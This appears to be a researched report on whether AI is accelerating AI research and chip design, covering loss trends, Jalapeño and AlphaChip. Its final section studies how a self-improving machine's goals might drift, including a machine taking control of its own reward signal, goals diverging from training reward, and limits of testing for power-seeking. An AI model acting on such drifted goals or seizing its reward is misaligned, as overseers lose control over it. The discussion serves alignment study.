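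The internal models that METR added make it hard to argue that there was a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate afterwards. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could argue this.

Industry-wide figures can also mislead because total revenue growth can accelerate even if no company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total accelerated because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

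### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

OpenAI has since published a different kind of evidence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare their models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text. He acknowledges that publishing the figures helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

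The measure, called log-perplexity or loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47%. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear with each of these small changes in score.

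In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of training runs, would have suggested a slower decline.

The sevenfold figure is based on loss, so it does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, which loss does not measure. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that when loss is held constant, publicly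 downloadable reasoning models still improve about half as fast as the best such models overall. If this holds for OpenAI too, loss fails to capture roughly half of current progress.

The break itself may also be doubtful. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The company also changed how its models divide text into fragments around the time of GPT-4o. If it did not correct for this, the earlier years could look flatter than they were, because longer fragments are harder to predict. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact, and a sevenfold change would be large for a measurement error.

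Even a perfectly measured loss would not show who or what caused the improvement. Raschka would like the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, addressed that distinction in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post of 4 December 2026. He wrote that most of the growth in capability in recent years has come from better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the most capable available, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. This supports METR's view that bigger training runs did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, but it does not show whether people or AI found the better algorithms. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps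 the most important resource" for AI research, so the research still needs chips even when training runs are efficient.

### Whether each round speeds up the next

The data support the claim that AI does much of the work, at least in coding. They also give good reason to believe that progress has sped up at Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR's judgement makes it likely that AI is a large part of the reason at Anthropic. They do not yet show that each round of improvement speeds up the next. METR compares two rates of progress, and the OpenAI calculation fits one straight line before February 2026 and a steeper one after it. The steeper line means progress is faster, but if progress were compounding, the line would curve upwards.

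Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that even a steady pace of progress at twice the earlier rate implies a great deal of AI assistance. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, software accounts for 45% to 58% of the growth in effective compute. If hardware grows as before, software has to improve about 2.7 to 3.2 times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

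If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, progress in software depends on the square root of labour, so the two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally report a factor of about 12, but such reports can be unreliable, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI was helping them.

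The calculation depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu left unsettled. If the two were very poor substitutes, no amount of AI labour alone could have doubled the pace. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against a severe shortage of compute for experiments, if AI caused most of the acceleration. AI may also have eased the shortage by choosing better experiments, as TasteVal suggests it can.

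Cotra's argument also suggests that the acceleration could compound. Because ideas get harder to find, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace. If it grows faster than that, the pace will rise again, and Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But that extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, which is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was not yet strong enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, though it was getting closer.

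A year of data covers few complete rounds. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, which leaves time for about four consecutive runs in a year. Companies can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model in later training, but nobody has published good evidence on how far this can go. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

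Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company meets it if it sees capabilities advance, or expects them to advance, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

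Direct evidence of compounding would come from a test showing that a new model is better than its predecessor at producing the next improvement, given the same compute and human help. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison run was a rough version of this test on a small scale, but no company has published one for the training of its leading models. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. With those figures, economists could estimate the returns parameter from the companies' research instead of inferring it from older fields such as computer vision.

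## How far AI can design and manufacture its own chips

AI can now turn a short specification into a working digital design with little human help, at least for small or simplified chips. It cannot make the chips itself, and people and their machines do nearly all the factory work, which takes longer than the design did. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI, chips or design tools.

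### Specification and logic

A chip project begins with the architecture, which defines the operations the chip will perform, how much memory will sit beside its processing units and how data will move between them. People still make most of these choices, usually with particular software in mind. Engineers then write the logic in a hardware description language, specifying what happens to the data on each tick of the chip's clock. AI has advanced fastest at this step because the work resembles programming.

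In 2023, researchers at New York University designed a very simple processor through conversations with a language model and had it made, as NYU Tandon's *From "Chip Chat" to "Chip In Hand"* describes. By December 2025, Design Conductor, an AI agent from the company Verkor, could design a complete processor in 12 hours from a 219-word list of requirements. The processor's estimated performance was about that of a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. The layout could not have gone straight to a factory. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch in 12 hours* (2026) notes that Verkor used an academic design kit, which only models a modern manufacturing process.

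Five months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that a new version could handle tasks 80 times larger. The team gave it a research paper on compressing the data that language models keep in memory. In 80 hours it designed an accelerator (a chip specialised for AI calculations) with 5,129 arithmetic units. The team tested the design on an FPGA, a chip whose internal connections engineers can rearrange after manufacture. FPGAs are slower than custom chips, but engineers can use them to test a design without paying for a production run.

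In August 2026, the startup Architect Labs claimed that its AI system had written all of the logic, tests, firmware and supporting software for an accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company demonstrated Redwood running language models on an FPGA at a trade conference. It also says the system can regenerate and recheck most of the hardware within 48 hours of a change to the specification.

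The company's performance figures are much less certain. It says Redwood would do 1.75 times as much work as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and drones, while using a little over half the power. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that this compares a real Nvidia product with a projection of Redwood's performance if Samsung manufactured it. The analyst Jon Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". The FPGA shows that the logic works, but because it has its own wiring, it can't confirm that a manufactured Redwood would reach the projected speed and power. Nvidia has also announced a much faster successor to the Orin Nano for the first half of 2027.

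Google's AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit in a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip, that was going into production. The circuit is used for matrix multiplication, and the change removed some bits it didn't need. TPU engineers checked the change before accepting it. This is a case of AI improving the hardware that AI runs on, but a very small one. Novikov and colleagues acknowledged that Google's ordinary design software had independently found the same saving at a later stage.

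### Checking the design

Mistakes in a finished chip are expensive to fix, so design teams put a lot of effort into verification, which means checking before manufacture that the design meets its specification.

Architect Labs says Redwood's tests achieved more than 95% coverage and that the first version it loaded onto an FPGA had no bugs. Coverage is the share of the design's code and intended behaviour that the tests exercised, not the share of faults they found. Redwood's AI system wrote both the design and the tests, so if it misread the specification, it could have made the same mistake in both. The FPGA runs provide some protection against this, and months of customer use would provide more.

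Formal proof is stricter because it covers every possible input. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes a project in which one person directed several AI agents through consumer subscriptions and submitted a small processor for manufacture within five weeks. No human wrote any of the processor's logic or reviewed any of the proofs. A program called Lean checked the proofs, and other tools checked that the circuit still matched its description after translation into gates.

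The agents needed this supervision, since the checks caught about 255 mistakes in two weeks of work on the project's mathematics. The proofs covered only part of the processor. In the version Hickey first submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) came from the machine-checked part of the design, and agents wrote the logic for the rest in the usual way. Hickey is also a specialist in formal methods, so another user might not have done as well.

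The processor is also tiny, with a tile of about 0.23 square millimetres. The main piece of silicon in a leading AI chip is thousands of times larger. Hickey sent the design to a community service that puts many small designs on one wafer to share the cost.

Even a proof shows only that a design matches its specification, which can leave out something important. A chip could perform every calculation correctly and still let an unauthorised program change its settings. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey, lists reliable ground truth and rigorous validation as unsolved problems for AI tools that look for such weaknesses. These problems would matter more if people had reason to distrust the AI that designed the chip.

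### Layout and the dispute over AlphaChip

Once the logic is ready, engineers place it on the silicon. They start with macros, large blocks such as memory arrays, and fit millions of smaller cells around them. A bad arrangement makes wires longer, which wastes power and slows the chip.

Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to place macros one at a time on a grid. Wiring every attempt in full would take too long, so the program scores each finished arrangement by its estimated wire length, density and congestion. It then adjusts its neural network to favour choices that led to better scores. Its developers said in a 2021 *Nature* paper that it took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as human ones on all key measures.

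Chip designers still disagree about AlphaChip's advantage. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, could not reproduce it in 2023. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) replied that the critics had not trained AlphaChip on earlier chips first, which was the point of the method. It added that they had used a twentieth as many programs to gather experience, stopped training too soon and tested on older manufacturing processes.

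The San Diego team then repeated its study with most of these objections in mind. In the latest version of Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, the researchers started from Google's own pre-trained network, used about ten times as many experience-gathering programs as before, doubled the length of training and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. These are their results for one of the larger designs, a four-core processor:

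| Method | Total wire length | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.9 m | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 10 hours |
| Commercial design software | 6.1 m | 39 minutes |
| Human experts | 6.5 m | not given |

Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that tries random changes and becomes less likely to accept harmful ones over time. It ran on ordinary processors, whereas AlphaChip also needed eight graphics chips. AlphaChip did better when laying out a smaller processor, where its design had shorter wires than the human experts' and better timing than the commercial software's. Overall, though, Cheng and colleagues found that annealing and human experts did better than AlphaChip with far fewer resources.

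The case for AlphaChip is that Google uses it. Goldie and colleagues say that engineers adopted 10 of its layouts in one TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. In a blind test at Google in 2020, it won 13 comparisons with one leading commercial program, lost 4 and tied 3. Against another, it won 15, lost 1 and tied 4. The commercial programs' licences forbid publishing the details of the test. *Nature* investigated complaints about the AlphaChip paper, decided not to retract it and published an addendum.

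AlphaChip's layouts are probably good enough for production, because Google would be unlikely to weaken a multibillion-dollar product to protect a research paper. But this doesn't show that they are better than what current commercial software would produce. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Google had not fully released the data and code by November 2025. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still treats expert quality as a goal, and suggests learning what a good arrangement looks like from experts' layouts. Thomas Andersen of Synopsys, which sells competing design software, said in 2026 that reinforcement learning had not really worked out for the field's core algorithms.

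AlphaChip's lead developers, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which is separate from Richard Socher's Recursive. On its exhibitor page for the Design Automation Conference, DAC's *Ricursive*, the company says it is building self-improving systems, "starting with chip design". SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026) reports that investors, including Nvidia's venture arm, valued it at $4 billion less than two months after its launch. Ricursive has apparently published no results for a chip of its own, so the valuation reflects what investors hope it will do.

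Faster layout may also do little to speed up chip design. If commercial software can place the macros of a four-core processor in 39 minutes, a faster method can save at most 39 minutes per attempt. Better layouts would still make better chips, but a shorter design cycle has to come mainly from other steps.

### Jalapeño, from design to production

The best evidence about a full-size AI chip comes from OpenAI's Jalapeño. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June and said it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with OpenAI's models speeding up parts of the work. The chipmaker Broadcom turned OpenAI's design into manufacturable silicon and supplied the networking, and Celestica helped build the boards and racks. OpenAI believes this was the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip.

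*OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a longer figure of about 16 months, from hiring the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. The two figures are compatible, because OpenAI counted from the start of design. Either would be fast compared with the two to three years that chip design usually takes, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*. Sequoia has invested in a company that promises to shorten that time, however.

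Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much time AI saved. OpenAI says in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that AI helped engineers explore possible designs and test them sooner. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and the close cooperation between its own hardware and software teams, while Shan and colleagues mention a large budget and a very strong team. No similar team designed the same chip without AI, so there is no baseline for comparison.

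OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI reduced the area of one type of arithmetic unit on its chip by 8% and of another by 10%. If the two types filled half the chip, which is only a guess, the saving would be about 4% or 5% of the total area. That is worth having on a chip that OpenAI plans to make in huge numbers, but it is small compared with the 1.5-fold yearly growth in computing power per dollar that Genewein and colleagues report for AI hardware in general.

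AI may have contributed more after the chips arrived. Each new language model needs kernels, small programs that perform its main calculations efficiently on a particular chip. OpenAI says its engineers, working with its coding agent and a recent model, got three publicly downloadable models running well on Jalapeño within two months, though none was in the original production plan. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. These improvements need no new chips, so they take effect as quickly as any other software change.

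Jalapeño performs well in the tests published so far. OpenAI reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as systems built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison. On the best figures available in August 2026, Jalapeño did more work than Rubin for the same power and about the same amount for the same money. The tests used short, single exchanges, which are easier to optimise for than the long tasks that AI agents perform.

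TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* points out that the chip is only for inference, which means running models that are already trained. The chip could therefore run more copies of an AI researcher, but OpenAI would still need other companies' chips to train the researcher's successor. OpenAI says it will keep buying chips from Nvidia and others for both training and inference.

Tape-out came fairly early in the process. Shan and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had been testing finished chips for only three months, so the first ones took about six months to arrive. A revised version, about 25% more efficient, was already at the factory. OpenAI planned to start using Jalapeño in its data centres by the end of 2026, and most of the chips on order should arrive towards the end of 2027.

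On that schedule, the project will take about 34 months from the start of design to large-scale production, including nine months of design. If AI had designed the chip instantly, OpenAI would still have waited about 25 months. Some of that time went on correcting a new team's first attempt, and AI could shorten the testing. But faster design alone could not have made the whole project even 1.5 times as fast.

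### Factories, memory and electricity

#### Lithography

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Jalapeño's main die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. For each layer of the circuit, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and other machines then etch away material or add more. Jalapeño's die is about as large as a lithography machine can expose at once, so OpenAI can't simply ask for a bigger one.

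The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, note that a fab can often start printing a new chip design without delay. A better lithography machine takes much longer to have an effect, because ASML has to build it and the fab has to install it. Research on these machines is also harder to automate than programming, because much of the knowledge passes from specialists to their apprentices and never reaches an AI company's training data, and because researchers have to test their ideas on physical equipment.

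#### Memory and packaging

A language model produces one word or word fragment at a time, and for each one the chip has to fetch a large part of the model's weights from memory. The chip's arithmetic units often sit idle until the weights arrive. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Jalapeño uses the newest generation, HBM4, probably from Samsung, according to Shan and colleagues. An AI that designed a perfect processor would still need memory from another company's fab, and would have to compete for it with other buyers such as Nvidia and AMD, which are also buying HBM4.

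Joining the processor to its memory is a separate manufacturing step called packaging. Jalapeño uses a TSMC process that mounts the pieces side by side on a base containing very fine wires. OpenAI had to finish designing the whole package, not just the main die, before tape-out. A shortage of packaging capacity or memory could delay finished chips even if TSMC had plenty of processors ready.

#### Electricity

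Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is currently short of electricity for its data centres, rather than money or floor space. It therefore designed Jalapeño to do as much work as possible per watt. Getting a grid connection often takes longer than building the data centre, so some operators have installed their own gas turbines.

Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its custom chips to supply 10 gigawatts of computing by 2029. A group of 128 Jalapeños, with the computers that control them, draws about 160 kilowatts, so 10 gigawatts would power about 8 million chips, before allowing for cooling. Somebody has to make, install and repair those chips and connect the power stations that run them.

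#### Robots

Wafers already move through modern fabs with little human handling. Automated vehicles carry them between machines, and software routes them. People still build the fabs, install and repair the equipment, and find out why a batch has failed. These jobs vary a lot from day to day, which makes them difficult for robots.

Davidson and colleagues define the chip production loop as robots doing all the work of producing chips, including work outside the fab such as mining and transporting raw materials and building the factories. They expect this to come last, partly because robotics has advanced relatively slowly. Chip production still depends on people at many stages, and no company is known to have built a fab with robots alone, let alone supplied one that way.

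### Three loops and their limits

Davidson and colleagues compare the three loops by asking what would happen if AI took over all the work in each one. Their figures are very rough:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delays | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research and engineering | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
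| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to adapt fabs, then many months to print the chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Building, supplying and running fabs | Years to build a fab | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude |

#### Delays

The delays limit how short each loop's generation time can be. Some software changes take much less than three months. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but a few chips make little difference to a company that already has millions. Sales of Nvidia's AI chips have been doubling about once a year, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many chips of a new design as there are existing chips would take about 12 months.

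Jalapeño's schedule suggests that a first attempt can take longer than that. The delays could also shrink, since better AI might find faster ways to train models or build fabs. Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as in recent years. As evidence that chip production could grow that quickly, they point to fruit flies, which each have a small brain and can double their numbers in about a day under good conditions.

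Fruit flies show that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly. They're weak evidence about chip factories, because a fruit fly grows in food that other organisms have already made, whereas a chip factory needs extremely pure materials and equipment from all over the world. Davidson and colleagues also point out that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a computer chip can.

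#### Odds

The percentages in the table apply to each loop on its own, and they again leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The slower loops have better odds. Chip technology does better mainly because chip research has had high returns in the past. Davidson and colleagues don't go above 65% because AI would replace only the thinking involved in that research and further gains may get harder as chips approach physical limits.

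In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which by itself would give only steady exponential growth. Growth accelerates if the robots also get better at their work, and it slows if ores and other materials become harder to extract. Because the loop is close to steady growth, a fairly small effect in either direction could decide whether growth accelerates. Davidson and colleagues think an 80% chance of acceleration is reasonable because innovation has historically more than made up for scarce materials.

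#### Room to grow

The last column of the table gives estimates of how far each loop could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits. For software, Davidson and colleagues suppose that training the first AI as capable as the best human experts takes 10^29 operations. They estimate that a person learns with about 10^24, so matching human efficiency would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude. They guess that software could improve by another seven, for a total of 12. They give 13 in their summary, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty.

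Chip production could grow by five orders of magnitude using energy available on Earth, and by another nine if machines in space captured all the sun's energy output. Together, the three loops could add 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 32 with all the sun's energy. Recent jumps between generations of models, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, took about three orders of magnitude each. By that measure, software has room for about four more jumps, chip technology for two, and chip production on Earth for nearly two.

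#### Landauer's limit

The figure of six orders of magnitude for chip technology depends on Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information. A bit that could be either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. Physicists measure this kind of uncertainty as entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall. The lost entropy therefore has to go into the surroundings as heat. The minimum is

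E = k · T · ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, around 300 kelvins, E is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Ordinary chips erase information all the time. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, nobody can tell which of three possible input pairs produced it.

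Present chips use far more energy than the limit requires. According to Shan and colleagues, the improved version of Jalapeño can perform 13.4 quadrillion operations a second on four-bit numbers, with a rated power of 700 watts. That is about 5 × 10^−14 joules per operation, or 18 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But each operation erases many bits. If Jalapeño became a million times as efficient, it would have enough energy per operation to erase only 18 bits, and an ordinary circuit for multiplying and adding four-bit numbers probably erases more.

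Six orders of magnitude therefore looks too generous if Jalapeño is the starting point. Davidson and colleagues made their estimate in March 2025, and some of the gain has since come from using less precise numbers. They expect only about two orders of magnitude from the present kind of chip, with the rest depending on technology that approaches the limit. Reversible computing, which never erases information, could in principle go beyond that limit, but it is a long way from practical use in AI.

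Landauer's limit is too distant to stop progress soon. If computing power per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 11 years to increase 100-fold and 34 years to increase a million-fold. Factories, materials and electricity are likely to slow the chip loops long before the limit does.

#### Which loop comes first

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software first, then chip technology, then chip production, and describe three ways this could happen. In the gradual version, better software and chip design are not enough to speed up progress, which accelerates only after robots start expanding the factories. In a less steady version, software improves a thousandfold very quickly, then improves more slowly until the hardware catches up. In the fastest version, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in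 chipmaking.

The bumpy version fits the chip projects of 2025 and 2026 quite well. AI agents have cut some design work from months to days, but going from tape-out to large-scale production still takes more than a year. The fastest version needs AI to shorten the factory stages too, and there is no sign of that yet in the Jalapeño or Redwood projects.

The order also affects who could slow the process. The software loop can run on existing chips, most of which are in the United States. Better chips would also require cooperation from companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Davidson and colleagues think the production loop might favour China and the Gulf states, which can build factories and power stations quickly.

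## Whether a machine's goals survive its own redesign

A machine that redesigns its chips or its training methods may produce a successor with different goals. Omohundro and Bostrom expected advanced machines to try to preserve their goals, but a machine could fail to do so. Its success would depend partly on what it could learn about its successor before building it.

### A machine that changes only what it can prove

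The Gödel machine is the strictest design for safe self-improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that starts with two programs, one that does its ordinary work and one that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, known facts about its surroundings, and its utility function, which might be the total reward expected over the rest of its life.

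The search program tries out possible rewrites together with possible proofs. It carries out a rewrite only after proving that switching to the new code gives higher expected utility than keeping the old. A rewrite can replace any of the software, including the search program itself. Keeping the old code would mean continuing to search, so the proof has to show that this rewrite is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the program carries out is the best choice available, provided the axioms don't lead to a contradiction.

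The machine judges each rewrite by its current utility function, so it would replace that function only if the replacement scored better by the current one. This protects the function as the designers wrote it, including any mistakes. If the machine's goal were to maximize reward and it found a way to control its own reward signal, it could prove that taking control was an improvement.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful with the time and memory it has. This restriction would probably exclude most of what AI developers do now, since they usually find out whether a training method works by trying it. New hardware adds another difficulty, because the axioms describe how a chip should behave, but no proof can establish that the factory made it without defects.

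Schmidhuber suggests that some changes may be easy to prove useful, such as making part of the search program twice as fast. But a faster search would also bring later rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good. The machine therefore needs some reason to rely on proofs it hasn't found yet.

### Why a system cannot vouch for its own logic

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

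Suppose a machine controls the cooling of a chip and wants to hand the job to a cleverer successor. Both reason in the same formal theory, T, and neither acts without a proof in T that the action is safe. The parent tries to show that the successor will be safe:

1. The parent reads the successor's code and proves that it will turn the fans down to 40% only if T contains a proof that 40% is safe.
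2. The parent then has to get from "T contains a proof that 40% is safe" to "40% is safe".

The parent usually can't take the second step, even though it relies on T itself, because it has to take that step inside T. This limit follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If □P means "T contains a proof of P", the theorem is that whenever □P → P is provable in T, P is already provable in T.

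The parent can prove "if T contains a proof that 40% is safe, then 40% is safe" only if it can prove that 40% is safe. The parent would therefore have to check every decision of its successor in advance, which would remove the reason for building a cleverer successor.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T contains a proof of L, then P", or □L → P. The logician Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences. Assume that □P → P is provable in T. Then each of the following is provable in T as well:

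1. By construction, L implies □L → P.
2. T is strong enough to express this reasoning about its own proofs. So if T contains a proof of L, it also contains a proof of □L → P. It follows that □L implies □□L → □P.
3. Checking a proof is mechanical, so □L implies □□L.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □L → □P.
5. Combining step 4 with the assumption □P → P gives □L → P.
6. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so L is provable in T, and therefore □L is too.
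7. P follows from steps 5 and 6.

If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If a theory could prove that all its own proofs are sound, it could prove any statement, including false ones such as that a burning chip is safe.

The successor may still be safe, but the parent can't prove it by this route, so a parent that requires proof will never hand its job to the successor.

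### Ways round the obstacle

The parent could use a stronger theory, made of T plus an axiom that everything provable in T is true. It could then approve a successor that uses T. But that successor could approve only machines with a theory weaker than T, and so on. A machine that started with ten such axioms could approve ten generations before the axioms ran out. This approach is poorly suited to recursive self-improvement because each generation is supposed to be better at reasoning than the last.

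Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid the decline, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. Too much trust in a successor also causes problems. Yudkowsky described a "procrastination paradox" in which a machine has to press a button at some point. It can prove that its successor will press the button, so it doesn't. Each successor reasons the same way, and none ever presses it.

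Another approach is for the parent to prove only that its successor applies the same safety check, not that the check works, but then the check can never improve. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, prefers a similar approach, in which researchers assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and let the system above it become very powerful. This should make it easier to argue that the system will behave well, but it rules out redesign at the deepest level.

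The most promising approach doesn't require a machine to prove that its successor is safe. A machine that maximises expected utility only has to consider this likely enough. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't obstruct agents that reason with probabilities, but that he didn't show that such agents tile. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind and studies versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received any evidence. Such an agent has less reason to regret its earlier plans, and so less reason to rewrite itself in ways its earlier self would have rejected.

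Probabilistic trust still leaves a small chance of losing the goals in each redesign, and that chance adds up over many redesigns, as in the earlier example of fifty.

### Tests instead of proofs

Trained neural networks do not produce proofs about their successors. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that working self-improving systems use statistical estimates and benchmarks instead of the Gödel machine's proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, depends on tests that people wrote.

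Benchmarks are an imperfect guide even to capability. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that a coding agent's benchmark score doesn't reliably show how much its later versions will improve. Their system therefore estimates an agent's potential from the performance of its descendants. This is closer to what the original Gödel machine tried to calculate, but it still measures only how well the descendants write code. A descendant that had picked up a different goal would still score well if it wrote excellent code. Liu and colleagues warn that self-improvement can move away from its intended direction when evaluation criteria differ from the real objectives.

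Before anyone could prove that a neural network's successor keeps its goals, they would have to state what those goals are, and the goals are hidden in billions of weights. For present systems, this is a bigger obstacle than Löb's theorem.

Tests give only limited evidence that a successor has kept its goals. If it passes n independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. A system with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Passing three thousand tests would thus rule out a failure rate much above one in a thousand, but only for situations like those in the tests. Testers cannot safely repeat the most important situation, a real opportunity to seize power, thousands of times.

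### Whether a misaligned machine would refuse to build a successor

A misaligned machine would face the same problem in aligning its successor that people face in aligning the machine. Salib (2024), a law professor, concludes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that many machines able to improve themselves would choose not to. The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with formal models, but he assumed that the machine could not solve alignment and could improve only by creating specialised assistants.

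In Salib's example, a machine is trained with a reward for making paperclips. It makes them by bending metal and comes to value the bending itself. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, so it comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the original standard because it makes more paperclips, but to the first machine it is a powerful rival that will use up all the metal.

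The machine can copy its reward formula, but it can't easily copy the goals it learned, because it can interpret its own weights no better than people can. Researchers have seen learned goals diverge from rewards. In one experiment that Salib describes, a program was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys, and was trained where keys were scarce. When the researchers put it somewhere with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

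Making exact copies would avoid retraining, but if the machine's goal is to be the one that bends metal, each copy is a competitor. Better hardware looks safer, because the machine's weights can stay the same. Salib grants this, but suggests that thinking much faster might change the machine's priorities. He also points out that it might need to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. Hardware upgrades therefore threaten the machine's goals least, but they also make it depend most on people.

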